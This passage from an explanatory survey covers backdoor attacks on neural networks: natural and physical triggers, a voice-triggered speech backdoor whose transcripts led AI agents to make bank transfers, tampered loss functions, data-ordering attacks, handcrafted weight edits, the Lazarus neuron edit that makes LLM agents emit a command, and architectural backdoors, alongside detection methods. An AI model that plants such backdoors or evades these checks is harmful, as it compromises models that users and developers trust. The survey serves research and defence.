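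The first networks that Nguyen and Tran trained responded to small pixel-level traces that warping leaves behind, rather than to the warp itself, so a defence that searches for small triggers could expose them. The researchers therefore warped another 20% of the training pictures with randomly altered fields and left the correct labels on them. To match the labels on both sets, the network had to distinguish the attacker's warp from other warps.

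They also tested whether people could spot the trigger. Forty participants learned how each attack worked and then judged 50 pictures of traffic signs, half of them altered. The participants mistook 38.6% of the warped pictures for genuine ones, compared with 8.7% of those with a patch and 1.4% of those with a blended pattern. The result for blending presumably depends on how strong the pattern is. Participants still caught most of the warped pictures, sometimes because a round sign was not quite round. Ordinary users, who would not know what to look for, would probably catch fewer.

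The warping field is the same for every picture. Li, Li and colleagues (2020), in *Invisible Backdoor Attack with Sample-Specific Triggers*, instead gave each picture its own trigger. If $G(x)$ is the poisoned version of a picture $x$, and $T(G(x))$ is the trigger it contains, their definition requires that

$$T(G(x_i)) \neq T(G(x_j)) \quad \text{whenever} \quad x_i \neq x_j$$

One attack uses steganography, the practice of concealing messages inside other data. One network, the encoder, hides a short piece of text in a picture as faint noise, and a second network learns to read it back. The same text produces different noise in different pictures. The victim's network learns to associate the hidden text with the target label.

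Li and colleagues tested this attack on 100,000 ImageNet photographs in 200 classes, with a poisoning rate of 10%, and on a set of celebrity faces. They report that it works on networks with and without defences. Many defences look for a single pattern that changes the answer on any picture, and this attack has no such pattern. But the poisoned pictures still have wrong labels, so someone who checked labels against pictures could find them.

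Text triggers have also become harder to notice. Early attacks inserted rare or misspelled words, while later ones used sentence structure or writing style, as Chapagain, Hamdi and Filali Boubrahimi (2026) describe in *Trigger-Invariant Contrastive Unlearning for Backdoor Removal*. Someone unaware of the backdoor is unlikely to type a meaningless string of letters but might well use an unusual sentence structure.

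### Objects in the scene

A physical object can set off a backdoor without anyone editing the digital image. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov used a green and yellow Android toy as another trigger for the photograph classifier that they had backdoored with a single pixel. Their code made the training data by drawing green and yellow rectangles on ordinary pictures and labelling them "hen", without using any photographs of the toy. They report 99% success on the backdoor task, with accuracy on clean images falling from 69.1% to 68.7%. They also tested the real toy in photographs taken at a zoo.

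When the trigger is an object sold in shops, it can appear in front of the camera by chance. In their experiments with glasses, Chen and colleagues tested whether other sunglasses and reading glasses would also set off the backdoor. None did, but a stranger who owns the same pair could still set it off by accident.

Most physical attacks also rely on wrong labels. *Clean-Label Physical Backdoor Attacks* (2024) tests object triggers with correctly labeled pictures in face recognition and animal classification. As in Saha and colleagues' attack, small changes to the poisoned pictures give them the features of pictures that contain the trigger. The paper concludes that the threat could be serious if the attacker chooses the right object and poisoning method.

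*Detecting Semantic Backdoors in a Mystery Shopping Scenario* (2026) treats physical backdoors as a special kind of semantic backdoor, in which the trigger is part of the scene's content. It also describes composite backdoors, which respond only when two particular objects appear together. Requiring both objects should make accidental activation rarer, since each may be common on its own. An object's colour can also be a trigger, and Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov give the example of a car in a rare colour.

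### Film reviews that mention Ed Wood

When a backdoor in a text model has a semantic trigger, such as a name, other people can set it off for the attacker. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov used "Ed Wood", the name of a filmmaker often called the worst director of all time, as the trigger for their film-review model.

They fine-tuned RoBERTa, an existing language model trained on general text, on 10,000 IMDb film reviews and kept another 5,000 for testing. The attack code, which was part of the training code, made poisoned examples during training by replacing a random part of a review with the name and changing the label to positive. It never altered the reviews stored on disk. An attacker who could only supply data might add similar examples by hand.

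Accuracy on the main task fell only from 91.4% to 91.3%. Among reviews containing the name, the share that the model classed as positive rose from 53% to 98%, so the backdoor reversed at least 96% of the clean model's negative classifications.

Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov give two real reviews that trigger the backdoor without any changes to their text. In one, the reviewer writes that even Ed Wood could have made a better film. In the other, the reviewer calls the film the worst they have ever seen and describes its director as "the poor man's Ed Wood". The clean model classifies both reviews as negative, but the backdoored model classifies them as positive.

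Neither reviewer knew about a backdoor. An attacker who wanted to improve someone's reputation could wait for people to write about that person. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov suggest that similar backdoors could affect models that screen job applications or detect abusive comments, where a person's name could change how the model treats them.

### A voice as the trigger

A speaker's voice can also be a trigger. Krčo and colleagues built speech recognition backdoors whose main target was the actor Judi Dench.

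Speech recognisers are trained to output the same words whoever says them, so information about the speaker tends to be faint inside the model. Krčo and colleagues therefore trained the model in two phases. In the first, it learned to identify 251 speakers from audiobook recordings while continuing to transcribe them. For the conventional speech recognisers, the combined loss was

$$L = L_{\text{ASR}} + 0.3\,L_{\text{spk}}$$

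where $L_{\text{ASR}}$ measures errors in the transcript and $L_{\text{spk}}$ measures errors in naming the speaker. The part of the network that named speakers was temporary, and they removed it after this phase.

In the second phase, they replaced the transcripts of Dench's recordings with "I am hacked" and mixed them with correctly transcribed recordings of other people. They used only two minutes of her real speech, plus 18 minutes generated by a program that imitates voices. They then tested the models on real recordings from other sessions. A model trained only on the second phase also learned the fixed phrase, but other people's voices were more likely to trigger the backdoor.

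Other payloads could do more damage. One added "not" to the target's sentences or removed it, reversing their meaning. Another appended an instruction to transfer $5,000, which appeared in 96.9% of the target's transcripts. When Krčo and colleagues passed these transcripts to AI agents with access to a simulated bank, the agents made the transfer in up to 87.5% of cases.

A filter for strange sounds has nothing to remove, because the trigger is the person's ordinary speech. A transcript also doesn't record whose voice it came from, so a reader could notice a strange instruction but not see what caused it.

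### When a natural trigger goes off by accident

An attacker who relies on a natural trigger gives up control over when the payload appears. Krčo and colleagues measured how often their backdoors responded to the wrong person. The table gives the payload rates for Dench, for other speakers in the same collection of celebrity recordings, and for speakers in FLEURS, a public speech benchmark that they had not used in training.

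| Model | Dench | Other celebrities | FLEURS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whisper-medium | 90.2% | 1.7% | 0.0% |
| Parakeet | 97.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Qwen2.5-Omni 3B | 77.4% | 3.8% | 26.1% |
| Qwen2.5-Omni 7B | 92.4% | 3.8% | 19.5% |

The two Qwen models are language models that accept audio directly. Both looked fairly selective on the celebrity recordings, but on FLEURS they produced the payload for about a fifth to a quarter of the clips. The figure for the smaller model varied widely between training runs. A developer who tested either model on this benchmark would find "I am hacked" in many of the transcripts.

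A natural trigger can also lower clean accuracy by an amount that is easy to estimate. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Clean Data Can Still Carry Backdoors*, searched ImageNet for visual patterns that many ordinary photographs already share, such as a similar patch of 4 by 4 pixels in the bottom right corner or a similar overall distribution of light and colour. They changed only the labels of the photographs with the pattern, not the photographs themselves. To use the backdoor on another photograph, the attacker inserts the pattern. They compared these triggers with artificial ones on the same network.

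| Trigger | Training photographs that naturally contain it | Clean accuracy | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 76.7% | – |
| Added patch | almost none | 76.5% | 99.1% |
| Blended pattern | almost none | 76.0% | 99.9% |
| Warp | almost none | 76.2% | 100.0% |
| Natural corner patch | 5% | 73.1% | 99.9% |
| Natural light and colour | 3% | 74.6% | 100.0% |

If 5% of ordinary photographs contain the trigger and the network gets nearly all of them wrong, a clean accuracy of 76.7% should fall by about 3.8 points, and it fell by 3.6. For the trigger in 3% of photographs, the same calculation gives 2.3 points, and the actual drop was 2.1. A buyer who knew what accuracy to expect could notice either drop.

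The changed labels would be even easier to notice. ImageNet has about 1,280 training photographs per class, so relabeling 5% of the whole collection as one class would make that class about 50 times its normal size. This method suits an attacker who trains the network and keeps the data private, as Lee and colleagues assume, but not one who only supplies photographs.

A backdoor with a natural trigger can spread to copies of the network. Lee and colleagues trained a second network to imitate the backdoored one, using only clean photographs. Backdoors with natural triggers worked more than 96% of the time in the copy, because some of the clean photographs contained the trigger. Those with artificial triggers worked less than 1% of the time.

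An attacker can avoid most of the loss in accuracy by choosing a rarer trigger. On a smaller network, Lee and colleagues reduced the share of relabelled photographs to 1%. The light-and-colour trigger still succeeded 99.7% of the time, with no loss of clean accuracy, but the corner patch's success rate fell to 70.2%. But rare triggers leave the attacker with few natural examples to train on, so Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov had to insert Ed Wood's name into other people's reviews.

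## Backdoors planted through training code and data order

Most of the attacks described so far leave altered pictures or wrong labels in the training data, where an inspector could in principle find them. Researchers have also planted backdoors without changing the stored data. In one attack, tampered code creates poisoned examples in memory during training. In another, every example is genuine and correctly labelled, and the attacker controls only which examples the model sees and when.

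### A second loss in the training code

Most developers build their training code from open-source libraries, commercial modules and their own additions, and dozens of people may contribute to one library. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov call their attack on the loss function blind because the attacker never sees the data or the model. The attacker does know the model's task and roughly what the data look like, which helps in choosing a trigger. White pixels, for example, would work badly in Arctic photographs.

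When the training program requests the loss on a batch, the altered function first computes the usual loss $\ell_m = L(\theta(x), y)$. It then copies inputs from the batch, adds the trigger to get $x^*$, assigns the attacker's labels $y^*$, and computes a second loss $\ell_{m^*} = L(\theta(x^*), y^*)$. It returns a weighted sum of the two:

$$\ell_{\text{blind}} = \alpha_0\,\ell_m + \alpha_1\,\ell_{m^*}$$

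The rest of the program is unchanged and adjusts the model to reduce whatever loss it receives, so it trains the model on both the main task and the backdoor task. A third loss term can also train the model to evade particular backdoor detectors.

The attacker has to choose the coefficients $\alpha_0$ and $\alpha_1$ well, or the model will fail to learn one of the tasks. Someone who controls the training can try several values and keep the best, but a blind attacker never sees the results. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov's code therefore calculates the coefficients during training with the multiple gradient descent algorithm, an existing method for training one model on several tasks.

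The *gradient* of a loss is a list of numbers, one for each weight in the network, giving how fast the loss rises as that weight increases. Training moves the weights in the opposite direction. The attack code computes a gradient for each task and chooses the coefficients that make the combined gradient as short as possible:

$$\min_{\alpha_0,\,\alpha_1} \left\lVert \alpha_0 \nabla \ell_m + \alpha_1 \nabla \ell_{m^*} \right\rVert_2^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad \alpha_0 + \alpha_1 = 1,\ \ \alpha_0, \alpha_1 \ge 0$$

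This stops the task with the larger gradient from dominating. Suppose a network has two weights, and the gradients are $(3, 0)$ for the main task and $(0, 1)$ for the backdoor task. With equal coefficients, the combined gradient is $(1.5, 0.5)$, and a small step reduces the main loss nine times as fast as the backdoor loss. The shortest combination uses coefficients of 0.1 and 0.9 and gives $(0.3, 0.9)$, which reduces both losses at the same rate. The code can do this for any data and any model because it runs inside the training program and has access to both.

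### A photograph classifier and a calculator

Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov used this attack to plant the "hen" backdoors mentioned earlier, whose trigger was a single pixel or an Android toy. They also tried a nine-pixel pattern, both in a network trained from scratch on ImageNet and in a pretrained one that they only fine-tuned.

| Training | Trigger | Clean accuracy without backdoor | Clean accuracy with backdoor | Attack success rate |
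|---|---|---|---|---|
| From scratch | Nine-pixel pattern | 65.3% | 65.3% | 99% |
| Fine-tuning | Nine-pixel pattern | 69.1% | 69.1% | 99% |
| Fine-tuning | Single pixel | 69.1% | 68.9% | 99% |
| Fine-tuning | Android toy | 69.1% | 68.7% | 99% |

No user would notice such small losses in accuracy. When a network was trained from scratch, the code changed the loss only after it had fallen below 2, so the network learned the backdoor late in training. This was enough time because learning to answer "hen" is far easier than learning the other 999 classes.

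The backdoor tasks were harder for the "calculator" model, which normally reads two-digit numbers but adds or multiplies their digits when a trigger is present. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov compared their balancing method with a fixed coefficient of 0.33 for each of the three losses.

| Model | Reading the number | Adding the digits | Multiplying the digits |
|---|---|---|---|
| No backdoor | 95.8% | 9.6% | 1.0% |
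| Backdoored, fixed coefficients | 94.5% | 93.1% | 94.0% |
| Backdoored, calculated coefficients | 96.0% | 95.2% | 95.5% |

(The model without a backdoor already "adds" correctly about a tenth of the time, because a number such as 07 equals the sum of its digits.)

The balanced model did slightly better on all three tasks. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov report an advantage of at least 3% on the main task, but their figures differ by only 1.6 points. They chose this experiment because they expected balancing to help most with complex or multiple backdoors. Yet with equal coefficients, the obvious guess for a blind attacker, both backdoors worked more than 93% of the time. The results show that tampering with the loss is effective, but an attacker may not need the balancing algorithm to do it.

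### What would expose the altered loss

Reviewers can find this attack by reading the code, but not by inspecting the stored data. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov found that manual review was the only defence for open-source training libraries. Three of the most popular libraries had automated tests for the loss function, but these checked only the shape of its output (the number and arrangement of values), not the values themselves. Values are harder to test because results on graphics processors vary with the hardware and with randomness in the system.

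According to the survey *Deep Learning Backdoors* (2020), the attack would pass unit tests, which check small pieces of code separately, because the added loss is meant to preserve normal training. A test could still catch it by comparing the loss on a fixed model and batch with the correct value. But the test would need a nearly trained model and many batches, because the malicious code may stay inactive until late in training and may alter only some batches.

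The attack also takes extra time and memory, since the program has to run the model on the poisoned inputs and compute additional gradients. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov reduced this overhead for their film-review model by attacking only 10% of the batches and replacing half of the inputs in each. The model's accuracy on clean inputs was 90.4% to 91.2% across runs with the attack and 90.7% to 91.4% without it. Users could notice the remaining overhead only if they knew how long training should take on their hardware with their settings, and many popular libraries don't provide these figures.

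Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov propose a defence that checks the *computational graph*, the record of every operation that leads from the input to the loss. Computing the second loss requires another pass through the model, which adds operations to this graph. An expert would check and sign the correct graph in advance, and the training program would compare the actual graph with the signed one at every step, because an attack can succeed even if it runs on only some steps. The defence works only if the attacker can't alter the signed graph or any code outside the loss computation. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov know of no efficient way to evade it under those conditions.

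### Reordering clean examples

The standard training method, stochastic gradient descent (SGD), relies on feeding examples to the model in random order. Developers rarely check that the order is random, as Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2021) point out in *Manipulating SGD with Data Ordering Attacks*. An attacker could control the order through the sampler, the storage system, the operating system or the disk.

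The order matters because each batch moves the weights slightly before the next batch arrives. Let $\theta_1$ stand for the weights at the start of a pass through $N$ batches, $\eta$ for the step size, and $g_j$ for the gradient that batch $j$ would give at the starting weights. $C_j$ is a table of numbers giving how that gradient changes as the weights move. The weights at the end of the pass are then approximately

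$$\theta_1 - \eta\,(g_1 + g_2 + \cdots + g_N) + \eta^2 \sum_{k<j} C_j\, g_k$$

The sum in brackets is the same for any order of the batches. The last term adds up the effect of every earlier batch $k$ on every later batch $j$, so it depends on their order. It is multiplied by $\eta^2$, which is usually small.

Shumailov and colleagues first used the order of training data to damage models. Rearranging whole batches reduced a CIFAR-10 classifier's accuracy from 90.5% to between 78% and 80%. Sorting individual pictures into new batches by their loss left the model close to random guessing. Their appendix shows that drawing fresh batches on every pass through the data kept accuracy above 89% under the first attack but did not stop the second.

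Neither attack plants a backdoor. A post on Light Blue Touchpaper, the Cambridge security researchers' blog, suggests that the order of training data could also make a model discriminate. In its hypothetical example, a credit-scoring model trains on fair data but starts with ten rich men and ten poor women. Such a brief start probably wouldn't have a lasting effect. In *Let the Neurons Die*, Li, Qiu and colleagues (2026) placed up to 100 specially chosen digits ahead of the rest of the 60,000 in MNIST. After five passes through the data, accuracy was 95.0% instead of 95.9%. This is only indirect evidence, because they ran each condition once and aimed to reduce accuracy rather than create bias.

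### Imitating poisoned examples with clean ones

To plant a backdoor, Shumailov and colleagues exploit the fact that a training step uses only the combined gradient of a batch. Two batches of completely different pictures will change the model in almost the same way if their gradients are similar. The attacker first makes a poisoned batch $\hat{X}$, with the trigger on every picture and the attacker's labels, and computes its gradient without training on it. The attacker then looks for a batch $X_i$ of clean, correctly labelled pictures with a similar gradient:

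$$\min_{X_i} \left\lVert \nabla L(\hat{X}, \theta_k) - \nabla L(X_i, \theta_k) \right\rVert^2, \qquad X_i \text{ drawn from the clean data}$$

Here $\theta_k$ stands for the model's current weights. Shumailov and colleagues tried 300 random batches and used the closest match. If the attacker can't read the model, they can take the gradients from a substitute model trained alongside it on the same batches.

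They trained a CIFAR-10 classifier normally for ten passes and then fed it batches chosen this way. The triggers were a flag-like pattern over the whole picture and a set of nine white lines. The table gives the attack success rate for three batch sizes, with the standard deviation across target classes.

| Attack | 32 pictures | 64 pictures | 128 pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10.9% ± 1.5 | 9.8% ± 1.3 | 10.0% ± 2.3 |
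| Flag, attacker reads the model | 91.0% ± 13.0 | 77.1% ± 17.0 | 69.5% ± 20.7 |
| Flag, attacker uses a substitute | 56.3% ± 19.6 | 48.8% ± 23.3 | 68.1% ± 18.6 |
| Lines, attacker reads the model | 33.9% ± 7.4 | 25.0% ± 3.8 | 21.8% ± 4.5 |
| Lines, attacker uses a substitute | 17.6% ± 3.7 | 16.6% ± 4.8 | 16.2% ± 4.0 |
| Openly poisoned pictures | 99.7% ± 0.2 | 99.6% ± 0.2 | 99.7% ± 0.4 |

Most models learned the backdoor within three to five of these batches. With the flag, clean accuracy was between 78% and 83%, about the same as without an attack.

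The best result comes close to that of ordinary poisoning, but it needed a conspicuous trigger and access to the model. Both triggers alter the equivalent of 30% of the image, and the lines trigger worked little better than chance when the attacker used a substitute model. The large standard deviations mean the attack worked much better for some target classes than for others. With the substitute model and batches of 32, the flag trigger caused errors on 79% of pictures but produced the attacker's chosen answer on only 56%, so many of the errors were not the one the attacker wanted.

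The backdoor experiments by Shumailov and colleagues use "batch replacement", in which some examples can appear repeatedly and others not at all. The method therefore also needs more than a change in the order of the data, although they describe it as reordering.

Sometimes no clean batch can match the poisoned batch's gradient. For example, if the second number in every clean gradient is twice the first, no combination of clean examples can produce the gradient $(1, 1)$. Shumailov and colleagues rule this out by assuming that clean gradients vary in every direction. That assumption can't be strictly true of their experiment, because CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training pictures and the network has millions of weights. The attacker has to rely on approximate matches, which may help explain the uneven results.

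### Distorting clean pictures to improve the match

*Augmentation Backdoors* (Rance, Zhao and colleagues, 2022) improved the match by altering the pictures slightly. Many developers use *augmentation*, code that randomly flips, rotates or distorts training pictures so that the model learns to cope with variation. The paper's malicious version of AugMix, an augmentation routine, instead calculates distortions that make a clean batch's gradient resemble that of a poisoned batch. This gives the attacker far more control than picking from 300 batches.

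With batches of 128, the attack succeeded 95.8% of the time on CIFAR-10, but clean accuracy fell from 83.8% to 79.1%. Checking the distorted images would not reveal the attack, because their labels are correct and the genuine routine could have produced them. However, the search for distortions slows training noticeably, and someone reading the source code could find it.

Rance and colleagues also tested a cruder routine that rotates some pictures by 45 degrees and changes their labels. The backdoor worked on every rotated picture without reducing accuracy on clean pictures, but anyone who compared labels with pictures after augmentation could see that some didn't match.

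### Checking that the order was random

Testing the loss function can't expose an ordering attack, because the function is correct. Reviewing the training code may not help either if the malicious code is in the disk or the operating system. A log of the examples that reached the model would be more useful, since it would show which ones were repeated or missing in a batch-replacement attack. *Protecting the integrity of the training procedure of neural networks* (2020) proposes a verifiable record that includes these examples' hashes and positions in the dataset, the random seeds, the loss function and the weights at regular checkpoints.

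Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023), in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, make the order itself checkable. They derive the random seed from the data:

$$s = H(h_1 \,\Vert\, h_2 \,\Vert\, \dots \,\Vert\, h_n \,\Vert\, r)$$

$H$ is a cryptographic hash function, $h_1$ to $h_n$ are the hashes of the individual training examples, $\Vert$ joins strings, and $r$ is a short number the trainer chooses. The seed determines the initial weights and the order of the data, and changing one bit of one example produces an entirely different order. An auditor can recompute the order and test whether the saved checkpoints match it. Choi and colleagues estimate that their new tests would add about 1.3% to the cost of training.

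With Choi and colleagues' test for order, an auditor can check only whether the model saw each example between the right pair of checkpoints. In their main experiment, the checkpoints were 1,000 steps apart. An ordering attack may need only a few batches, so it could fit between two checkpoints. Repeating that part of the training might reveal the change, but repeating the whole run would take too much compute. Choi and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't yet detect backdoors planted by adding small amounts of data.

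A customer who pays for outside training can check for backdoors by giving short stretches of the same training run to several cloud companies and comparing the resulting models (Jia, Wyllie and colleagues, 2025, *Backdoor Detection through Replicated Execution of Outsourced Training*). When half of the companies were malicious and each planted a different backdoor, this method identified 99.6% of them. It assumes that some companies are honest and that the malicious ones do not cooperate. It would probably also miss a blind attack in the customer's own code, because every company would run the same altered loss function and return a similar model.

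## Backdoors written into weights, architecture or compiler

Checks on the training run miss attackers who act before or after it. These attackers can alter the network's design before training, edit the weights afterward, or tamper with the compiler that translates the trained model into machine code. None of these attacks requires poisoned training data or malicious training code.

### Editing the weights of a finished network

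In *Handcrafted Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, Hong, Carlini and Kurakin (2021) planted backdoors by directly changing the weights of an already trained network. The attacker needs only 50 to 250 ordinary pictures of the kind the network classifies.

The attack works because a trained network has many parts that hardly matter to its main task. Hong and colleagues found that they could alter about 90% of the filters in a convolutional network, one at a time, and lose less than 5% accuracy. They picked neurons that mattered little to the main task but responded a little differently when the trigger was present. They then changed the weights leading into these neurons, layer by layer, until the neurons' outputs on pictures with and without the trigger barely overlapped, and connected the last of these neurons to the class the attacker wants. For deeper networks, they also adjusted the trigger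 to suit the network.

They tested this on handwritten digits, photographed house numbers, CIFAR-10 and celebrity faces. The attack succeeded at least 96% of the time, and accuracy on clean inputs fell by at most about 3 points. The edit took a few minutes on the simpler networks and about an hour on the face recogniser. On CIFAR-10, 50 pictures were enough to reach 100% success, while ordinary poisoning needed at least 1,000 poisoned examples for comparable success. Other researchers have used weight edits to target the faces of particular people.

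Fine-tuning could undo such an edit, so Hong and colleagues added a safeguard. Many neurons compute a weighted sum and output zero if the sum is negative. Suppose the sum is about 2 on ordinary pictures and 9 on marked ones. Lowering the neuron's bias by 2 makes it output roughly 0 on ordinary pictures and 7 on marked ones. Fine-tuning on ordinary pictures then hardly changes the weights attached to this neuron, because their gradients are close to zero. After five passes of fine-tuning, the attack still succeeded 88% to 100% of the time.

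Bober-Irizar, Shumailov and colleagues (2022), in *Architectural Backdoors in Neural Networks*, got the opposite result. They handcrafted backdoors in networks that read German road signs, and the backdoors disappeared after one pass of fine-tuning on Belgian signs. The choice of data may explain much of the disagreement. Hong and colleagues fine-tuned on more pictures of the same kind, whereas a new country's signs could activate neurons that output zero on the old ones. Bober-Irizar and colleagues' handcrafted backdoors also seem to have been weaker before fine-tuning, since even with the best of 50 on CIFAR-10, the network classified 19.6% of marked pictures correctly. The safeguard probably helps against light retraining on similar data, but an attacker could not count on it if the victim retrains the network for a new task.

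Hong and colleagues also tested their attack against defences that change or inspect the network. One of these, fine-pruning, deletes filters that are inactive on clean pictures, on the theory that a backdoor is likely to use them. They had avoided such filters in their handcrafted backdoors, and the attack still succeeded at least 81% of the time. On CIFAR-10, though, backdoors from ordinary poisoning survived pruning better than the handcrafted ones.

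Another defence, Neural Cleanse, searches for a small pattern that changes the network's answer on almost any picture. When the trigger was a checkerboard larger than 12 by 12 pixels, Neural Cleanse flagged the handcrafted digit networks at most 10% of the time. Even a 12-by-12 trigger covers nearly a fifth of an MNIST image, so anyone looking at the input would see it.

Hong and colleagues believe that no automatic method will ever catch every backdoor of this kind. An attacker who knows the defence can adapt to it, and can change any of millions of weights by any amount. They compare the problem to finding an unknown backdoor in a compiled program. The analogy doesn't prove their claim, but cryptographers have since constructed backdoors that provably resist some forms of detection.

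### Lazarus: editing a few neurons in a language model

In November 2026 Microsoft researchers published a similar attack on language models, which they call Lazarus. A language model writes its output one *token* (a word or part of one) at a time. An *agent* is a language model connected to software that carries out the commands the model writes and feeds the results back to it. Many people run agents on models they have downloaded, often versions that a stranger has compressed or fine-tuned.

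Zeng, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *Lazare, veni foras*, looked for dormant neurons, which barely affect the model's predictions on normal text. In the last layer that contains such neurons, they changed a few so that each became active only after the trigger and pushed the model towards one particular token. A payload therefore takes about one neuron per token. The trigger is ordinary text, which can appear in the user's request or in something the agent reads while working. The researchers calculated the new weights directly, then refined them with a few hundred training steps, leaving the rest of the model unchanged.

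The table shows results for two models when the trigger appeared during the agent's work. The payload was a harmless command that prints a marker, and it never appeared in test sessions without the trigger.

| Model | Neurons edited | Example sessions used | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron-Terminal-8B | 7 | 23 | 98.8% |
| Nemotron-Terminal-8B | 7 | 2,405 | 99.7% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 6 | 23 | 51.0% |
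| Qwen3.6-27B | 6 | 2,393 | 83.7% |

These rates come from recorded sessions, in which the researchers supplied the earlier tokens of the payload and checked whether the model predicted the next one. This is easier than producing the whole command unaided, but Nemotron also did that in about 99% of triggered sessions, according to The Hacker News' *Microsoft Researchers Show AI Agents Can Be Backdoored* (2026). In one of these unaided tests, the command also appeared in 0.14% of sessions without the trigger.

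Agent programs use different command formats, and the backdoor was less reliable when it had to handle several of them. Zeng and colleagues made one edit to the Qwen model for use with several agent programs. The edited model predicted the full command correctly in 75% of triggered sessions with one program and 26% with another, both used in training, and in 40% with a third that was not used in training.

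A payload of a few tokens can do serious damage, because a short command can fetch and start a longer program. How much damage it can do depends on what the user has allowed the agent to do. Microsoft has not seen attackers use the method.

Zeng and colleagues say that benchmarks do not reveal the backdoor, and the evidence for this is fairly good but not conclusive. On a 2026 mathematics competition, the original Qwen model solved 65.8% of problems per attempt, and the two edited versions solved 65.4% and 65.8%. On a test of 88 agent tasks, the original completed 41 and each edited version completed 37. The models attempted each task once, so a difference of four could easily be chance. A buyer who saw only the lower score would have no reason to suspect a backdoor.

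The edit is easier to find in the weights. Zeng and colleagues gave AI agents 114 edited models and 103 clean ones, one at a time, without the original weights for comparison. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra identified 73% of the edited models and wrongly flagged one clean model, but it gave no verdict on the other 102 clean ones. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 identified 56% of the edited models and mistook another 41% for clean.

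A simpler detector, which uses measurements such as the size of each neuron's weights, caught 32 of 35 edited models and wrongly flagged 3 of 31 clean ones. At that rate, it would wrongly flag nearly a thousand models on a website hosting 10,000 clean ones. It may also do worse on other kinds of edit, because the edited models in this test were variants of the same three models the researchers had used to fit the detector. Hong and colleagues, for instance, kept their altered filter weights within the normal range for each layer and found that a statistical check could not easily pick out their networks.

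Comparing a model with the original weights is more reliable. *Microsoft researchers demonstrate hidden backdoor technique for AI agents* (Pogorelec, 2026) explains that ordinary fine-tuning changes many weights a little, while Lazarus changes a few by a lot. The comparison requires a trustworthy copy of the original, which is one reason for developers to sign their models.

Lazarus also suggests that weight editing no longer takes much expertise. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, came up with the central idea on its own in February 2026, and the Microsoft team then spent months developing and testing it. That November, in *TrojanMaxxing* (Bagchi, 2026), AI agents edited models that handle both images and text. The agents planted backdoors without retraining the models, and the backdoors succeeded 93% to 100% of the time on content moderation and 78% to 100% on reading text in images.

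### A backdoor in the network's design

A cautious user could throw away a stranger's weights and retrain the network from random ones. This removes any backdoor stored in the weights, but the code for the architecture may still come from someone else. Bober-Irizar and colleagues point out that people commonly copy such code from public projects and that several slightly different versions of the same well-known design are in circulation, so a small malicious change would not look out of place.

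The attacker that Bober-Irizar and colleagues consider doesn't know what weights the network will end up with, so can't predict what the trigger will look like once a picture has passed through a few layers. The researchers therefore added a connection that carries the original picture past those layers to a later point in the network. They placed a detector on this connection and built it only from fixed operations, which have no weights to train.

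The trigger was a 3-by-3-pixel checkerboard. The detector multiplies its response to very bright pixels by its response to very dark ones, so the product is large only where both kinds occur close together. An earlier version looked for a white square, but plain white areas in ordinary pictures could set it off. When the checkerboard is present, the detector adds numbers to the later layer that are large enough to outweigh everything the network has computed about the picture.

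Bober-Irizar and colleagues compared this with two attacks on the weights, training 50 CIFAR-10 networks for each method and keeping the best.

| Attack | Clean accuracy | Accuracy with the trigger |
|---|---|---|
| None | 81.4% | 77.8% |
| BadNets | 81.2% | 10.1% |
| Handcrafted weights | 77.0% | 19.6% |
| Architecture | 80.2% | 10.0% |

Random guessing among ten classes would be right 10% of the time. The architectural backdoor did no better here than BadNets, but only it survived retraining. When the researchers reset the weights of all three backdoored networks and trained them to recognise 12 celebrities, the trigger had no effect on the BadNets and handcrafted networks, but it reduced the accuracy of the architecturally backdoored network to chance. In one example, that network identified every face with the trigger as Will Smith.

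The attacker had not chosen Will Smith. The detector disturbs all the classes in the same way, and the newly trained weights determine which one the network predicts. This version of the attack could stop a camera from recognising people, but could not make it mistake one person for another of the attacker's choosing.

### Why changing the weights does not help

Langford, Shumailov and colleagues (2024), in *Architectural Neural Backdoors from First Principles*, removed this limitation and gave a simple construction that shows why retraining fails. Let $f(x)$ be the list of scores that an ordinary network gives to the classes, and let $d(x)$ be a detector that returns 1 if the trigger is present and 0 if not. The backdoored network computes

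$$f^*(x) = f(x)\,\bigl(1 - d(x)\bigr)$$

On an ordinary picture, $d(x)$ is 0 and the network behaves as it would without the backdoor. If the picture contains the trigger, every score is zero, whatever the weights are. Fine-tuning, pruning and training from scratch change only the weights, which are all in $f$.

Even a defender who knows the trigger cannot train the backdoor away. Suppose the defender adds correctly labeled pictures with the trigger to the training data. Training adjusts the weights according to the gradient of $f^*$, which is $(1-d(x))$ times the gradient of $f$. For these pictures $d(x)=1$, so the gradient is zero and the network learns nothing from them. The defender has to remove $d$ from the design.

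The argument depends on the detector outputting exactly zero on ordinary pictures. Bober-Irizar and colleagues' detector gave small non-zero values, and training can cancel an effect that occurs often enough. They saw this happen when they searched automatically for backdoored designs. The designs they found did slightly worse on marked pictures, but almost all of these backdoors disappeared within a few passes of training.

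Langford and colleagues built their detectors from logic gates. A NAND gate takes two yes-or-no inputs and returns "no" only if both are "yes". Any yes-or-no test can be built from enough NAND gates. The researchers made one from addition, subtraction and a standard function that returns a number's sign, none of which has weights. A detector for any chosen pattern can therefore consist entirely of components that ordinary models use.

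One taxonomy divides architectural backdoors into 12 types, according to how the design detects the trigger, how it carries the signal through the network, and whether the attacker can choose which wrong answer the network gives. On CIFAR-10, all 12 succeeded every time without reducing accuracy on inputs that lacked the trigger. The median increase in running time was 5.4%, although one backdoor made the network take more than a hundred times as long. The median backdoor added nine lines of code.

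Langford and colleagues trained networks with and without these backdoors from the same random starting point, and the final weights were bit-for-bit identical. A defence that examines only the weights therefore cannot tell such networks apart.

### Finding a backdoor in the design

A network's architecture is written in code, so a person or program can inspect it. Bober-Irizar and colleagues suggest rejecting any architecture with a direct connection from the input to the output, and looking for unusual components. These checks would catch their own backdoor but probably not all of Langford and colleagues' backdoor types, since some send the signal through the network's normal layers.

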